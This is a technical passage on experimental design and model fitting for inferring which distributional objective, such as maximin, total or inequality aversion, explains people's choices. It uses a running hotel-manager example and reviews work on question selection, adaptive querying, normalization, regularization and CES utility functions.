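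A manager who mixes several objectives can give the same answers as one who follows a single objective. With two recipients, and with inequality measured by the gap between them, any mixture reduces to a weight on the maximum and a weight on the minimum. If the weight on the minimum is positive, each question tests whether the ratio of the maximum's weight to the minimum's is above a threshold. The manager prefers (12, 2) to (9, 8) if the ratio is above 2, (4, 10) to (6, 6) if it is above ½, and (5, 9) to (4, 4) if it is above −⅕.

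| The answers match | Weight on maximum ÷ weight on minimum | Ratio for someone who follows only that objective |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | above 2 | no limit |
| Maxsum | ½ to 2 | 1 |
| Maximin | −⅕ to ½ | 0 |
| Inequality aversion | below −⅕ | −1 |

A manager with a ratio of 0.4 cares a good deal about the better-off guest but answers all three questions like a pure maximin manager. Adding a choice between (6, 6) and (5, 10), which has a threshold of ¼, would reveal the difference. Three questions can place a person in one of four ranges, but estimating the weights requires more questions.

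In the table, the maxsum answer is always on the right, so a participant who always pressed the right-hand button would look like a maxsum chooser. Repeating each question with the options swapped removes this problem, and swapping which guest is better off guards against favouritism towards one guest. Extra repeats are most useful where the relevant difference is small. The minimum differs by 6 between (12, 2) and (9, 8) but by only 1 between (4, 4) and (5, 9), so a maximin manager will make more mistakes on the second question.

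### Choosing from a large pool of questions

With more objectives or options, finding diagnostic questions by hand becomes impractical. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, give a procedure for psychologists who want to know which strategy a person uses:

1. Work out what each strategy predicts for every available question.
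2. For every pair of strategies, measure how far apart the predictions are on each question.
3. Average these distances over all the pairs to give each question a score.
4. Select the questions with the highest scores.
5. Check that the selected questions include a good one for every pair of strategies, and replace some of them if they don't.

The fifth step is easy to skip, but it is essential for the hotel manager. The choice between (6, 6) and (4, 10) separates four of the six pairs of objectives, while each of the other two questions separates three. An analyst who looked only at average scores would fill the set with that question and similar ones, such as the choice between (7, 7) and (5, 11). No number of these questions would separate maximin from inequality aversion.

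Jekel and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated people who each used one of five strategies to judge which of two options was better from four yes-or-no cues. Each simulated person answered 60 questions, with error rates of 10 to 25 per cent. Using the choices alone, the analysis identified the right strategy 76.1 per cent of the time when the procedure had selected the questions, 41.6 per cent when the questions were a random sample, and 18.4 per cent when they came from the bottom of the ranking, which is close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

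When the analysis also used decision times and confidence ratings, the figures rose to 92.9 per cent for selected questions and 89.3 per cent for random ones. Other kinds of data can therefore make up for poor questions, but only if the theories predict those data. Maximin, for example, is a rule for scoring options and does not predict how long a decision should take.

The same paper describes what can happen when a test has few diagnostic questions. The priority heuristic is a proposed rule for how people choose between gambles. In the first published test comparing it with established theories, it made the same prediction as one of them, cumulative prospect theory, on 89 per cent of the questions. The heuristic did much worse when later researchers used more questions on which the two disagreed.

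### Holding one objective constant

Experimenters often try to isolate an objective by holding another constant. Gates and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for targeting one objective at a time, because doing so ignores the correlations among the others. With two recipients, the correlations become as strong as they can be:

| Held constant | Example options | What happens to the rankings |
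|---|---|---|
| Sum | (6, 6), (5, 7), (4, 8), (3, 9) | Minimum and equality agree; maximum is the reverse |
| Minimum | (4, 5), (4, 7), (4, 10) | Maximum and sum agree; equality is the reverse |
| Maximum | (12, 3), (12, 6), (12, 9) | Minimum, sum and equality all agree |
| Shares | (2, 4), (3, 6), (5, 10) | Maximum, minimum and sum all agree |

If each option has only two numbers, fixing one objective leaves one number free to vary, so every other objective must rise or fall with it.

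Questions that hold the minimum constant, such as (4, 5) against (4, 10), are still useful because they give a clean comparison between maxsum and inequality aversion. But a maximin manager is indifferent between those drinks and will choose more or less at random. An analyst who hasn't included maximin among the candidate objectives will therefore count some of that manager's answers as support for maxsum and the rest as support for inequality aversion.

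More recipients make it possible to isolate the objectives being compared. With four guests, the allocations (2, 7, 7, 12) and (3, 4, 9, 12) have the same total and the same maximum. The second has a higher minimum but is less equal by both the Gini coefficient and the variance. Only maximin and inequality aversion distinguish the two options, with maximin favouring the second and inequality aversion the first.

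### Removing dominated options

Researchers also tend to remove options that look pointless because another option is better in every way. This changes the correlations between the objectives. Suppose a question offers four drinks with scores of (6, 6), (5, 9), (3, 12) and (2, 4). A researcher removes (2, 4) because it is worse than (6, 6) on every objective.

| Correlation across the drinks | With (2, 4) | Without (2, 4) |
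|---|---|---|
| Minimum and sum | 0.50 | −0.93 |
| Minimum and equality (product of shares) | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Maximum and sum | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The drink (2, 4) has both a low minimum and a low sum, which made maximin and maxsum appear to go together. Its shares are also fairly equal despite the low minimum, which weakened the link between maximin and inequality aversion. Without this drink, maximax and maxsum form one group, and maximin and inequality aversion form an opposing group. Gates and colleagues removed options of this kind and found the same two groups in their questions.

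Removing (2, 4) loses less information than the change in the correlations suggests. A careful manager would hardly ever serve it, so keeping it would have taught the analyst little about the weights. Occasionally including an obviously bad option is still useful for checking whether participants are paying attention.

Removing dominated options does more harm under the definition economists usually use, in which an option is dominated if another gives every recipient more. (5, 9) then dominates (4, 4), and removing (4, 4) eliminates the only question in the three-question design that separates maximin from inequality aversion. With two recipients, whenever those objectives disagree, the less equal option has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum. A researcher can still avoid dominated options by putting a different guest ahead in each option. For example, maximin and inequality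 aversion disagree on the choice between (4, 6) and (12, 5), but neither option dominates because the second guest gets slightly more under (4, 6).

### Optimal designs and their assumed weights

Statisticians can turn the search for good questions into a calculation. A *D-optimal* design is the set of questions that makes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix as large as possible. For two objectives the determinant is

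$$\det I = I_{11} I_{22}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $I_{11}$ and $I_{22}$ are the information about each weight on its own and $\rho$ is the correlation between the objectives within questions. The determinant grows when the options differ more on each objective and shrinks when the objectives overlap. Asking the same two-option question twice gives a determinant of zero, because the weights are then not identifiable.

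The matrix depends on how likely the person is to choose each option, which depends on the unknown weights. So to find a D-optimal design, a researcher has to assume some weights, calculate the choice probabilities, add up the information for a trial set of questions, and then swap questions in and out until the determinant stops increasing.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a manager's weights on the minimum and on a small gap, but can ask only two of the three questions. The table gives the determinant for each pair, first assuming both weights are zero, and then assuming a weight of 1 on the minimum and zero on the gap.

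| Questions asked | Both weights zero | Weight of 1 on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) or (4, 10); (4, 4) or (5, 9) | 12.25 | **4.05** |
| (6, 6) or (4, 10); (12, 2) or (9, 8) | 20.25 | 0.08 |
| (4, 4) or (5, 9); (12, 2) or (9, 8) | **68.06** | 0.53 |

The best pair under one assumption is a poor one under the other. If the manager chooses at random, the pair (12, 2) and (9, 8) looks excellent because the drinks differ so much. If the manager cares about the minimum, they will pick (9, 8) 99.8 per cent of the time, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the answer.

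Market researchers traditionally assumed weights of zero. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, show that reasonable non-zero guesses lead to better designs, because the researcher can then choose options that the person finds about equally attractive. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given level of error by 10 to 50 per cent. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the assumed weights were badly wrong. A fairness study may start with less idea of the weights than a consumer survey does. A small pilot, or a design that does reasonably well under several assumptions, reduces the risk from a bad guess.

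### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

An adaptive design uses each answer to choose the next question, so it depends less on the initial guess. In the hotel example, the analyst first asks the manager to choose between (6, 6) and (4, 10). If the manager picks (6, 6), the next choice is between (4, 4) and (5, 9). If the manager picks (4, 10), it is between (12, 2) and (9, 8). When the manager makes no mistakes, two answers are enough to separate four objectives, while a fixed set of two-option questions would need three.

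*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot should choose questions when people do make mistakes. The robot begins with a probability distribution over the possible weights, asks the person which of several movements they prefer, and updates the distribution using Bayes' rule and the softmax choice model. It then repeats the process with another question.

At the time, a popular method was to ask the question expected to remove the most probability from the possible weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options, even though the answer reveals nothing. This happens because the score is highest when the robot cannot predict the answer, and it can never predict a choice between identical options. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the person prefers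 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

They recommend choosing the question with the largest expected *information gain*:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the questioner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the person's weights $w$. The best questions have answers that the questioner can't predict but the person can give confidently. For identical options both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

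Suppose the four objectives are equally likely at first, and that a manager chooses the option their objective favours 90 per cent of the time. After the manager chooses (6, 6) over (4, 10), the probabilities are 45 per cent each for maximin and inequality aversion and 5 per cent each for maximax and maxsum. Offering a choice between (4, 4) and (5, 9) next would yield an expected 0.53 bits of information, compared with 0.21 bits for repeating the first question and 0.12 bits for offering a choice between (12, 2) and (9, 8).

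In simulations of four tasks, each with 100 sets of true weights, choosing questions by information gain recovered the true weights faster than the older method. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. Letting simulated users answer "About Equal" reduced the number of wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping when no remaining question would be informative enough to justify asking it.

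An adaptive design still relies on its model of the person and its list of objectives. If inequality aversion is missing from the list, the analyst has no reason to ask for a choice between (4, 4) and (5, 9), because the three remaining objectives all favour (5, 9). The analyst might then become very confident in maximin without asking the question that could count against it. A few fixed questions that test other objectives help guard against this with little extra effort.

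### Asking which feature mattered

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference. They model the second answer as

$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_f\, \theta_f\, |\Delta_f|\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\beta_f\, \theta_i\, |\Delta_i|\right)}$$

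where $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two options on feature $f$, $\theta_f$ is the person's weight on that feature, and $\beta_f$ sets how reliably the person names the feature that mattered most. A person is more likely to name a feature if they care about it and the options differ on it.

Asking people why they chose an option could help distinguish maximin from inequality aversion. A manager who picked (6, 6) over (4, 10) can say whether the reason was that one guest would get only 4 or that the guests would get unequal amounts. The answer can separate the two objectives even when no available pair of options does.

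In a study with 10 participants, Basu and colleagues learned one set of weights from 20 ordinary comparisons and another from 20 comparisons with the extra question. When the participants saw how each set would make the car drive in new situations, they chose the driving learned with the extra question 74 per cent of the time. That set was learned from twice as many answers, so some of the advantage may come from having more data. In a small pilot, people also made more consistent comparisons when they had to name a feature. The researchers suggest this may be because their method then chose pairs of options that differed on only a few features.

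Letting people skip the extra question when they were unsure improved learning in simulations. The improvement disappeared when the method accounted for likely skips when choosing questions, even though that made its model of people more accurate. Basu and colleagues suspect that this interacted badly with their rule for choosing questions, which Bıyık and colleagues later criticised.

The method requires features that people can understand and tell apart. That is easy for speed and lane position but harder for the minimum and equality, which people often conflate. A manager who has never distinguished the two may name whichever sounds better. The answer is evidence of how the manager explains the choice, and an analyst should check it by asking the manager to choose between options such as (4, 4) and (5, 9).

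### Instruments built to separate social motives

When the chooser is also a recipient, researchers can use existing tests instead of designing their own. Kerschbamer (2015) introduced one, the Equality Equivalence Test, in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*. According to *Social interaction effects*, an experiment on risky choices, each question offers an equal and an unequal division between the chooser and an anonymous partner. The unequal division gives the chooser more than the partner in half of the questions and less in the other half.

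Suppose the equal division gives both people 10. In one series of questions, the unequal division gives the partner 14 while the chooser's payoff rises from 8 to 12. A chooser who accepts the unequal division at 9 gives up 1 to help someone who is ahead, and one who refuses it at 11 gives up 1 to avoid being behind. In a second series, the unequal division gives the partner 6, so a chooser who accepts it at 9 gives up 1 to hurt the partner, and one who refuses it at 11 gives up 1 to protect them. The payoff at which the chooser switches divisions shows the direction and strength of their concern, and the switching points from the two series form a two-dimensional index.

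A version with ten questions in *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, an experiment on voting, sorts people into nine types. They correspond to three attitudes towards the partner in each of the two positions:

| | Helps when behind | Neutral when behind | Harms when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps when ahead** | Altruistic | Maximin | Inequality averse |
| **Neutral when ahead** | Kiss-up | Selfish | Envious |
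| **Harms when ahead** | Equality averse | Kick-down | Spiteful |

Maximin and inequality-averse choosers behave alike when they are ahead of their partner. When they are behind, maximin choosers are indifferent to the partner's payoff because they themselves are the worst-off, while inequality-averse choosers will give up some of their own payoff to reduce the partner's. The test relies on this difference in direction, not on a particular formula for inequality. Its precision depends on the size of the steps between questions. Someone who would give up only a tiny amount to avoid being behind is hard to tell from someone who is neutral, so the maximin group may include people with a weak dislike of inequality.

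*Measuring Hearts and Minds* (Epper and Mitrouchev, 2025) uses the same contrast to separate altruism from inequality aversion. Both motives lead people to give money away when they are ahead. When they are behind, altruism still favors raising the other person's payoff, but inequality aversion favors lowering it. One of the 20 tasks offers seven divisions, ranging from 420 for the chooser and 480 for the other person to 480 and 660. Moving from the first division to the last gains the chooser 60 but increases their shortfall from 60 to 180. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, this is worthwhile only if the dislike of being behind, $\alpha$, is below 0.5. Three similar tasks have thresholds of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.75, so the four tasks place each person's $\alpha$ within a range.

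The Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider is a series of decisions about how to divide money with another person, with six primary items and nine optional secondary items (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019). The primary items measure how much people care about the other person's payoff, but they do not show whether a generous person wants a high total or equal payoffs. The secondary items are meant to distinguish these motives, according to UBC Sauder's guide to the measure, *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider*. Such an item could offer a choice between (8, 8) and (8, 13), with the chooser's payoff first. The chooser gets 8 either way, so choosing (8, 8) suggests a dislike of inequality, while choosing (8, 13) suggests concern for the total.

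However, the minimum is also 8 either way, and the guide lists no maximin category for the secondary items, so they are less suitable than the Equality Equivalence Test for separating maximin from inequality aversion. The slider gives stable results, with a correlation of 0.915 between people's scores on two occasions. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found it the most stable of three measures, but also that it sorts random answers unevenly among its categories, so a careless participant may appear to have a particular motive.

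Sometimes two motives favour the same option in every question, so the experimenter has to change the situation itself. People who choose a division without knowing which position they will occupy may prefer (6, 6) to (4, 10) because they care about equality, or because they don't want to risk getting 4. Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, gave 92 students 40 such problems and then 40 matching gambles with the same possible payoffs but no other person involved. Any difference between a student's answers to the two sets reflects concern for how wealth is distributed. Although the average difference was close to zero, in one analysis of individual students about 33 per cent favoured equality more than their gambles implied, and 28 per cent favoured a larger total more.

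### Questions that are too easy, too close or too strange

Making two options more different usually separates the objectives better, but only up to a point. If two options differ on a single objective, then under the softmax model an answer is most informative about that objective's weight when the person would choose the better option about 92 per cent of the time. An answer gives about an eighth as much information when that figure is 62 per cent, because the answer is mostly noise, and about a fifth as much when it is 99.8 per cent, because the answer is almost certain in advance.

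With several objectives, two options can be about equally attractive either because they hardly differ or because large differences cancel out. The drinks (6, 6) and (6, 7) hardly differ. The drinks (6, 6) and (4, 10) differ a lot, but a manager who cares about both the minimum and the total may find them about equally attractive because the second drink's higher total makes up for its lower minimum. Huber and Zwerina's gains depend on balancing real differences like these, while Bıyık and colleagues warn about questions whose options are nearly the same. An analyst should therefore look at the options themselves as well as the predicted probabilities.

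Questions with large cancelling differences are hard to answer. Someone who faces dozens of them may start looking at only one number, such as the lower utility in each option, to save effort. The analyst would then find a strong preference for maximin that the questions had produced.

Unusual questions can also change how people decide. Few hotel managers have to consider giving both guests less for the sake of equality, and a participant asked to choose between (4, 4) and (5, 9) may suspect a trick or a test of arithmetic. Jekel and colleagues note that people are less likely to use a strategy when the selected questions put it at a disadvantage, so a study can underestimate how common that strategy is in ordinary life. They suggest mixing diagnostic questions with distractors. If the distractors resemble everyday decisions, the analyst can also fit the weights to the diagnostic questions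 and check whether those weights predict the answers to the distractors. If the predictions clearly fail, that would suggest that people were deciding differently when the questions looked strange.

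## Choosing and fitting the choice model

Even when the questions are good, two analysts can credit different objectives for the same manager's answers if they set up the softmax model differently. Seemingly technical decisions, such as which units to use or whether to fix the scale, can make an ambiguity worse or hide it by producing a single answer that the choices do not support.

### Measuring equality

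The analyst has to choose a formula for inequality, and the formula affects how much inequality aversion overlaps with maximin. The four-drink question offers (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (12, 2). Across these drinks, the correlation between equality and the minimum is 0.48 if equality means a small gap between the guests, 0.57 if the gap is divided by the total, and 0.68 if equality is the product of shares.

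Although the gap overlaps least of the three measures, it is the worst choice if maxsum is also in the model, because two guests' sum and gap together determine the minimum. Either of the other two measures avoids this problem, but the analyst is then relying on its curve having the right shape.

Another option is to estimate the curve, which avoids assuming a shape that may be wrong. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, did this with 73 students who chose between two ways of dividing points with another player. They raised the difference between the players' payoffs to a power and estimated that power for each student. It averaged 1.38, so large inequalities mattered disproportionately. But when they simulated choosers with known powers, the fitted powers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true ones, so the data barely determine this extra parameter.

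### Normalizing the objectives

The objectives are on different scales. In the four-drink question, the sums run from 7 to 15 and the minimums from 2 to 5, so a weight of 1 on maxsum changes the score much more than a weight of 1 on maximin. Gates and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each objective by its best value in the choice set. They acknowledge that this discards information about questions where an objective's values are unusually high or low, but preferred it because raw values don't reflect the alternatives on offer.

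Dividing an objective by the same number in every question would only change its units, which the freely estimated weights would offset, leaving every prediction the same. Dividing by a number that varies between questions is an assumption about how people choose. It implies that a manager torn between (6, 6) and (4, 10) is equally torn between (60, 60) and (40, 100).

Dividing each objective by its best value on the menu also means that adding a drink can reverse a preference between two others. A manager with a weight of 0.35 on maximin and 0.65 on maxsum gives (5, 8) a score of 0.913 and (4, 11) a score of 0.930, and so prefers (4, 11). If (1, 29) joins the menu, the best total doubles to 30, so differences in the total count for half as much. The scores become 0.632 and 0.605, and the manager now prefers (5, 8). People's preferences do sometimes depend on the other options, but here the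 analyst has assumed this dependence instead of finding it in the data.

Normalization can also favour one of two overlapping objectives. Dividing scores by the best value leaves (6, 6) and (4, 10) a third apart on maximin but only 0.18 apart on equality. The same weight therefore has more effect when it is on maximin, so a procedure that limits the total weight will tend to put weight on maximin, even though both objectives favour the same drink. Setting the worst option in each set to 0 and the best to 1 would make the two objectives tie. Comparing how much each objective changes the choice probabilities is safer than comparing the weights.

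### The scale and how much each choice counts

Suppose a manager faces the four-drink question and picks (4, 11), the drink with the highest total. This drink is a close second to (12, 2) on maximax. How strongly the choice favours maxsum over maximax depends on the scale. The table shows this, with each objective divided by its best value in the set.

| | Scale of 1 | Scale of 10 |
|---|---|---|
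| Probability of (4, 11) under maxsum | 0.294 | 0.56 |
| Probability of (4, 11) under maximax | 0.292 | 0.30 |
| Evidence for maxsum per choice, in log-units | 0.008 | 0.64 |
| Choices needed for a ratio of 20 to 1 | about 390 | about 5 |

The evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It adds up over choices, and a total of about 3 corresponds to a ratio of 20 to 1. The manager behaves the same way in both columns, and only the analyst's assumption about consistency differs.

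The figure of 390 is too low, because a maxsum manager with a scale of 1 would choose (4, 11) only 29 per cent of the time and would often choose (12, 2), which favours maximax. On average, an answer from such a manager provides about 0.005 log-units of evidence, so the analyst would need about 580 answers. With a scale of 10, the average is 0.38 log-units, and about eight answers are enough.

Although 10 may be the wrong scale for maximax, no scale raises its probability for (4, 11) above 0.35. At a scale of 0, maximax gives every drink a probability of 25 per cent, and at a very large scale it predicts (12, 2) every time. Its probability for (4, 11) peaks in between, at a scale near 4.5. Maxsum's probability for (4, 11) approaches 1 as the scale grows. If each objective gets its own best scale, three choices of (4, 11) in a row therefore favour maxsum by more than 20 to 1. An analyst comparing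 objectives should estimate a separate scale for each.

The data can show that a fixed scale is too small. Gates and colleagues scored drinks between 0 and 1 with no separate scale, which is equivalent to a scale of 1. With those scores, the model can't give any drink in a set of four more than a 48 per cent probability of being chosen. Yet in one of their experimental conditions, participants chose the model's top-ranked drink 73 per cent of the time, even for people and questions left out of the fit, so their choices were much more consistent than the model allowed.

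A single scale also treats every question as equally hard. Robson and Bone (2018), in *Giving to Varying Numbers of Others*, asked 84 people to divide money among groups of 2 to 12, including themselves, and let the noise in their model vary with the complexity of the decision. For the hotel manager, spotting the lowest number is easier than adding up totals, so a manager who cares about the total may make more mistakes. In a model with one scale, those mistakes could look like a lack of interest in the total.

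### How constraints can put all the weight on one objective

A small fixed scale has another effect when the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The explanation below is derived from the softmax formula, not taken from the literature.

The *log-likelihood* measures how well a set of weights fits. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the person's actual choices. When the scale $\beta$ is small, the logarithm for a choice of option $k$ from a set of $n$ options is approximately

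$$\log P(k \mid C) \approx -\log n + \beta \sum_q w_q \left(F_q(k) - \bar F_q\right)$$

where $\bar F_q$ is the plain average of objective $q$ over the options in the set. The terms left out involve $\beta^2$ and higher powers, so they hardly matter when $\beta$ is small. Adding up over all the answers gives

$$\text{log-likelihood} \approx \text{constant} + \beta \sum_q w_q S_q$$

where $S_q$ is the total amount by which the chosen options beat their sets' averages on objective $q$. This is a straight-line function of the weights. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, $\sum_q w_q S_q$ is a weighted average of the $S_q$, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. The best fit is then a *corner solution*, with a weight of 1 on one objective and 0 on the rest.

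A manager who cares equally about maximin and maxsum and has a scale of 10 would, if asked the four-drink question repeatedly, choose (5, 8) about 55 per cent of the time and (4, 11) about 40 per cent. On average, the chosen drink exceeds the set's mean by 0.19 on the minimum, 0.10 on the sum, 0.07 on equality and 0.05 on the maximum. An analyst who fixes the scale at 1 will conclude that the manager cares only about the minimum, and more answers will make the analyst more certain of these wrong weights.

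If maximin and maxsum are the only candidates, the fitted weights depend on the fixed scale as follows.

| Fixed scale | Weight on maximin | Weight on maxsum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

With a scale of 1, the model predicts that even a manager who cared only about the minimum would choose (5, 8) just 33 per cent of the time. The real manager chooses it far more often. Fitting can't raise the scale to make the predicted choices more consistent, so it instead moves all the weight to the objective that best distinguishes the chosen drinks from the others.

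A fitted weight of exactly 1 can be weakly supported. After 20 typical answers, the correct, equal weights would still be half as likely as the fitted ones. The analyst could instead treat every split between the two objectives as equally plausible beforehand and average over the splits in proportion to how well they fit the answers, which would give maximin a weight of about 0.63.

The same constraints can produce a unique answer even when the data don't determine one. The manager who took (6, 6) over (4, 10) 73 per cent of the time made choices that fit maximin and inequality aversion equally well. But if the two weights must sum to one, the weight on maximin that fits the data perfectly is 1 when the scale is fixed at 3, 0.44 when it is fixed at 4, and 0.11 when it is fixed at 5.

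Gates and colleagues used both restrictions. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, maximin received a weight of exactly 1 in four of the five conditions of their first experiment. Participants may really have cared mainly about the worse-off guest, but this method would also return a weight of 1 for many people with a milder concern. A simple remedy is to let the weights take any total, which is the same as estimating the scale. The weights can then be divided by their total if shares are easier to read.

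Requiring weights to be non-negative is also risky, because some people dislike what others value. In the seven-parameter function that Stanley and colleagues eventually chose, a third of the students had a negative weight on the other player's payoff. With non-negative weights, those students would appear indifferent to the other player's payoff, or their choices would be attributed to another term that favors lowering it, such as a dislike of being behind.

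### Lasso, ridge and priors

Analysts often penalize large weights, which is called *regularization*. Let $\theta_q$ be the scale times the weight on objective $q$, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. The *lasso* maximizes the log-likelihood minus $\lambda \sum_q |\theta_q|$, and *ridge* maximizes the log-likelihood minus $\lambda \sum_q \theta_q^2$. The two penalties behave very differently when objectives are correlated.

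If two objectives have identical values, the choices determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose the sum is 4. Ridge penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 for weights of 2 and 2 but 16 for 4 and 0, so the even split has the lower penalty. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4 in both cases, so the slightest difference between the objectives is enough for the lasso to keep one and drop the other.

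In the example of (6, 6) against (4, 10), the difference is that dividing by the best value leaves more variation in the minimum than in equality. A lasso or ridge penalty too weak to affect the quality of the fit would give these results:

| | $\theta$ for maximin | $\theta$ for inequality aversion | (6, 6) over (4, 10) | (5, 5) over (6, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 3.00 | 0 | 73% | 38% |
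| Ridge | 2.30 | 1.27 | 73% | 44% |

The data come from the first question alone, so a manager who cared only about inequality would produce exactly the same table. The lasso's choice of a single objective therefore doesn't show that inequality is irrelevant to the manager, and ridge's split of the weight between two objectives doesn't show that the manager has two motives.

Which objective the lasso keeps also depends on the units. If the analyst uses raw utilities for the minimum and writes the product of shares as a percentage, the two drinks differ by 2 on the minimum and by 4.6 on equality. The lasso now drops maximin and keeps inequality aversion. Analysts therefore usually rescale every objective to the same spread before applying a penalty, but when objectives are nearly tied, the one the lasso keeps will still vary from sample to sample.

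Requiring non-negative weights to sum to one at a fixed scale is a kind of lasso, because it fixes the total $\sum_q \theta_q$ that the lasso penalizes. A small fixed scale corresponds to a heavy penalty. This also explains why the constraint tends to select a single objective.

In Bayesian terms, each penalty corresponds to a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Ridge corresponds to a bell curve centred on zero, and the lasso to a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. A reasonable prior soon stops affecting the estimated weights if the choices distinguish between objectives, but it determines the estimates if they don't. Refitting with a different prior quickly shows which case applies.

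A penalty can affect the attribution even when the analyst adds it only for convenience. Stanley and colleagues found that, in most of their models, multiplying all the weights by a constant left the predictions nearly unchanged, so their fitting software often stopped too early. They added a small ridge penalty that pulled the weight on the chooser's own payoff towards 1 and the other weights towards 0, then removed it before comparing models. This is sensible for comparing fits, but where different weights fit equally well, the penalty helped determine which weights they reported.

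### One fit for everyone or one for each person

An analyst with data from many participants can fit one set of weights to everyone's choices together, or fit each person separately and average the weights. The two methods can give different weights even with perfect data.

Suppose ten managers answer three questions: (6, 6) or (4, 10), (4, 4) or (5, 9), and (12, 2) or (9, 8). Five follow maximax and choose (4, 10), (5, 9) and (12, 2). The other five follow maximin and choose (6, 6), (5, 9) and (9, 8). A single softmax model fitted to all 30 answers, using raw utilities, puts a weight of about 0.35 on the maximum and 0.24 on the minimum. Its most likely answers are (4, 10), (5, 9) and (9, 8), which are the maxsum answers, but no manager gave all three.

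Separate fits would correctly identify five maximax managers and five maximin managers. Averaging those fits gives each objective a weight of one half, which accurately describes the group but not a typical manager, because a person who weights the maximum and minimum equally is a maxsum chooser. Reporting how many managers are of each type avoids this problem.

Separate fits also have a weakness, because each uses few answers. If a manager answers almost at random, a constrained fit may still put all the weight on whichever objective happened to match a few more choices. That manager then counts as much in the average as one who always followed a single objective. In the pooled fit, the random answers largely cancel out, so the consistent manager has more influence. A gap between the pooled fit and the average of the separate fits may therefore mean that people have different objectives,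 that they differ in consistency, or only that the separate fits are noisy.

*Multilevel* models offer a compromise. They estimate both the spread of weights across the group and each person's weights, and pull a person's estimate towards the group average when their answers are few or erratic. This reduces noise but does not help distinguish overlapping objectives. If no question separates maximin from inequality aversion, the prior will determine how the group's weight is split between them, and each person's estimated split will follow the group's.

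### The CES function and its difficulty at the maximin end

The models so far add up weighted objectives. Economists often use a single formula instead, the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) utility function, which moves gradually from concern for the total to concern for the minimum. Inukai, Shimodaira and Shiozawa (2022), in *Revisiting CES utility functions for distributional preferences*, write it for a person who divides money between themselves and someone else:

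$$u(x_1, x_2) = \left(\alpha x_1^{-\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, x_2^{-\rho}\right)^{-1/\rho}$$

Here $x_1$ is the chooser's payoff, $x_2$ is the other person's, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the chooser's payoff. $\rho$ sets how much extra importance the lower payoff has. The function approaches a weighted sum of the two payoffs as $\rho$ approaches −1, and the lower of the two as $\rho$ approaches infinity.

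With equal weights on the two guests, a hotel manager with a CES function prefers (4, 10) to (6, 6) when $\rho$ is below about 0.5 and (6, 6) when it is above. The single parameter $\rho$ replaces the separate weights on maxsum and maximin, so those weights can no longer trade off against each other. However, the analyst can no longer include dislike of inequality as a candidate objective, because the function rises whenever anyone gains, so no value of $\rho$ favours (4, 4) over (5, 9). Robson and Bone call their version of this parameter inequality aversion, but it measures priority for people with less. If a manager disliked inequality enough to choose (4, 4), a CES analysis would treat that choice as a mistake.

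Inukai and colleagues are concerned that $\alpha$ gradually stops affecting choices as $\rho$ grows. When $\rho$ is very large, the term for the lower payoff is much larger than the other, and the function is roughly that payoff multiplied by its weight raised to the power $-1/\rho$. This exponent is close to zero, so the multiplier is close to 1 whatever the weight, and in the limit $\alpha$ is not identifiable.

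The trouble begins well before the limit. If giving up one pound provides the other person with one pound, the chooser's best division satisfies

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1+\rho)}$$

An analyst can turn this around to find the $\alpha$ that a person's behaviour implies.

| Share the chooser keeps | Implied $\alpha$ if $\rho = 0$ | Implied $\alpha$ if $\rho = 9$ |
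|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 |

At $\rho = 9$, someone who keeps 60 per cent looks almost completely selfish. Inukai and colleagues report the same instability in data from two earlier experiments, where slight differences in how much people kept could produce large differences in the estimated $\alpha$.

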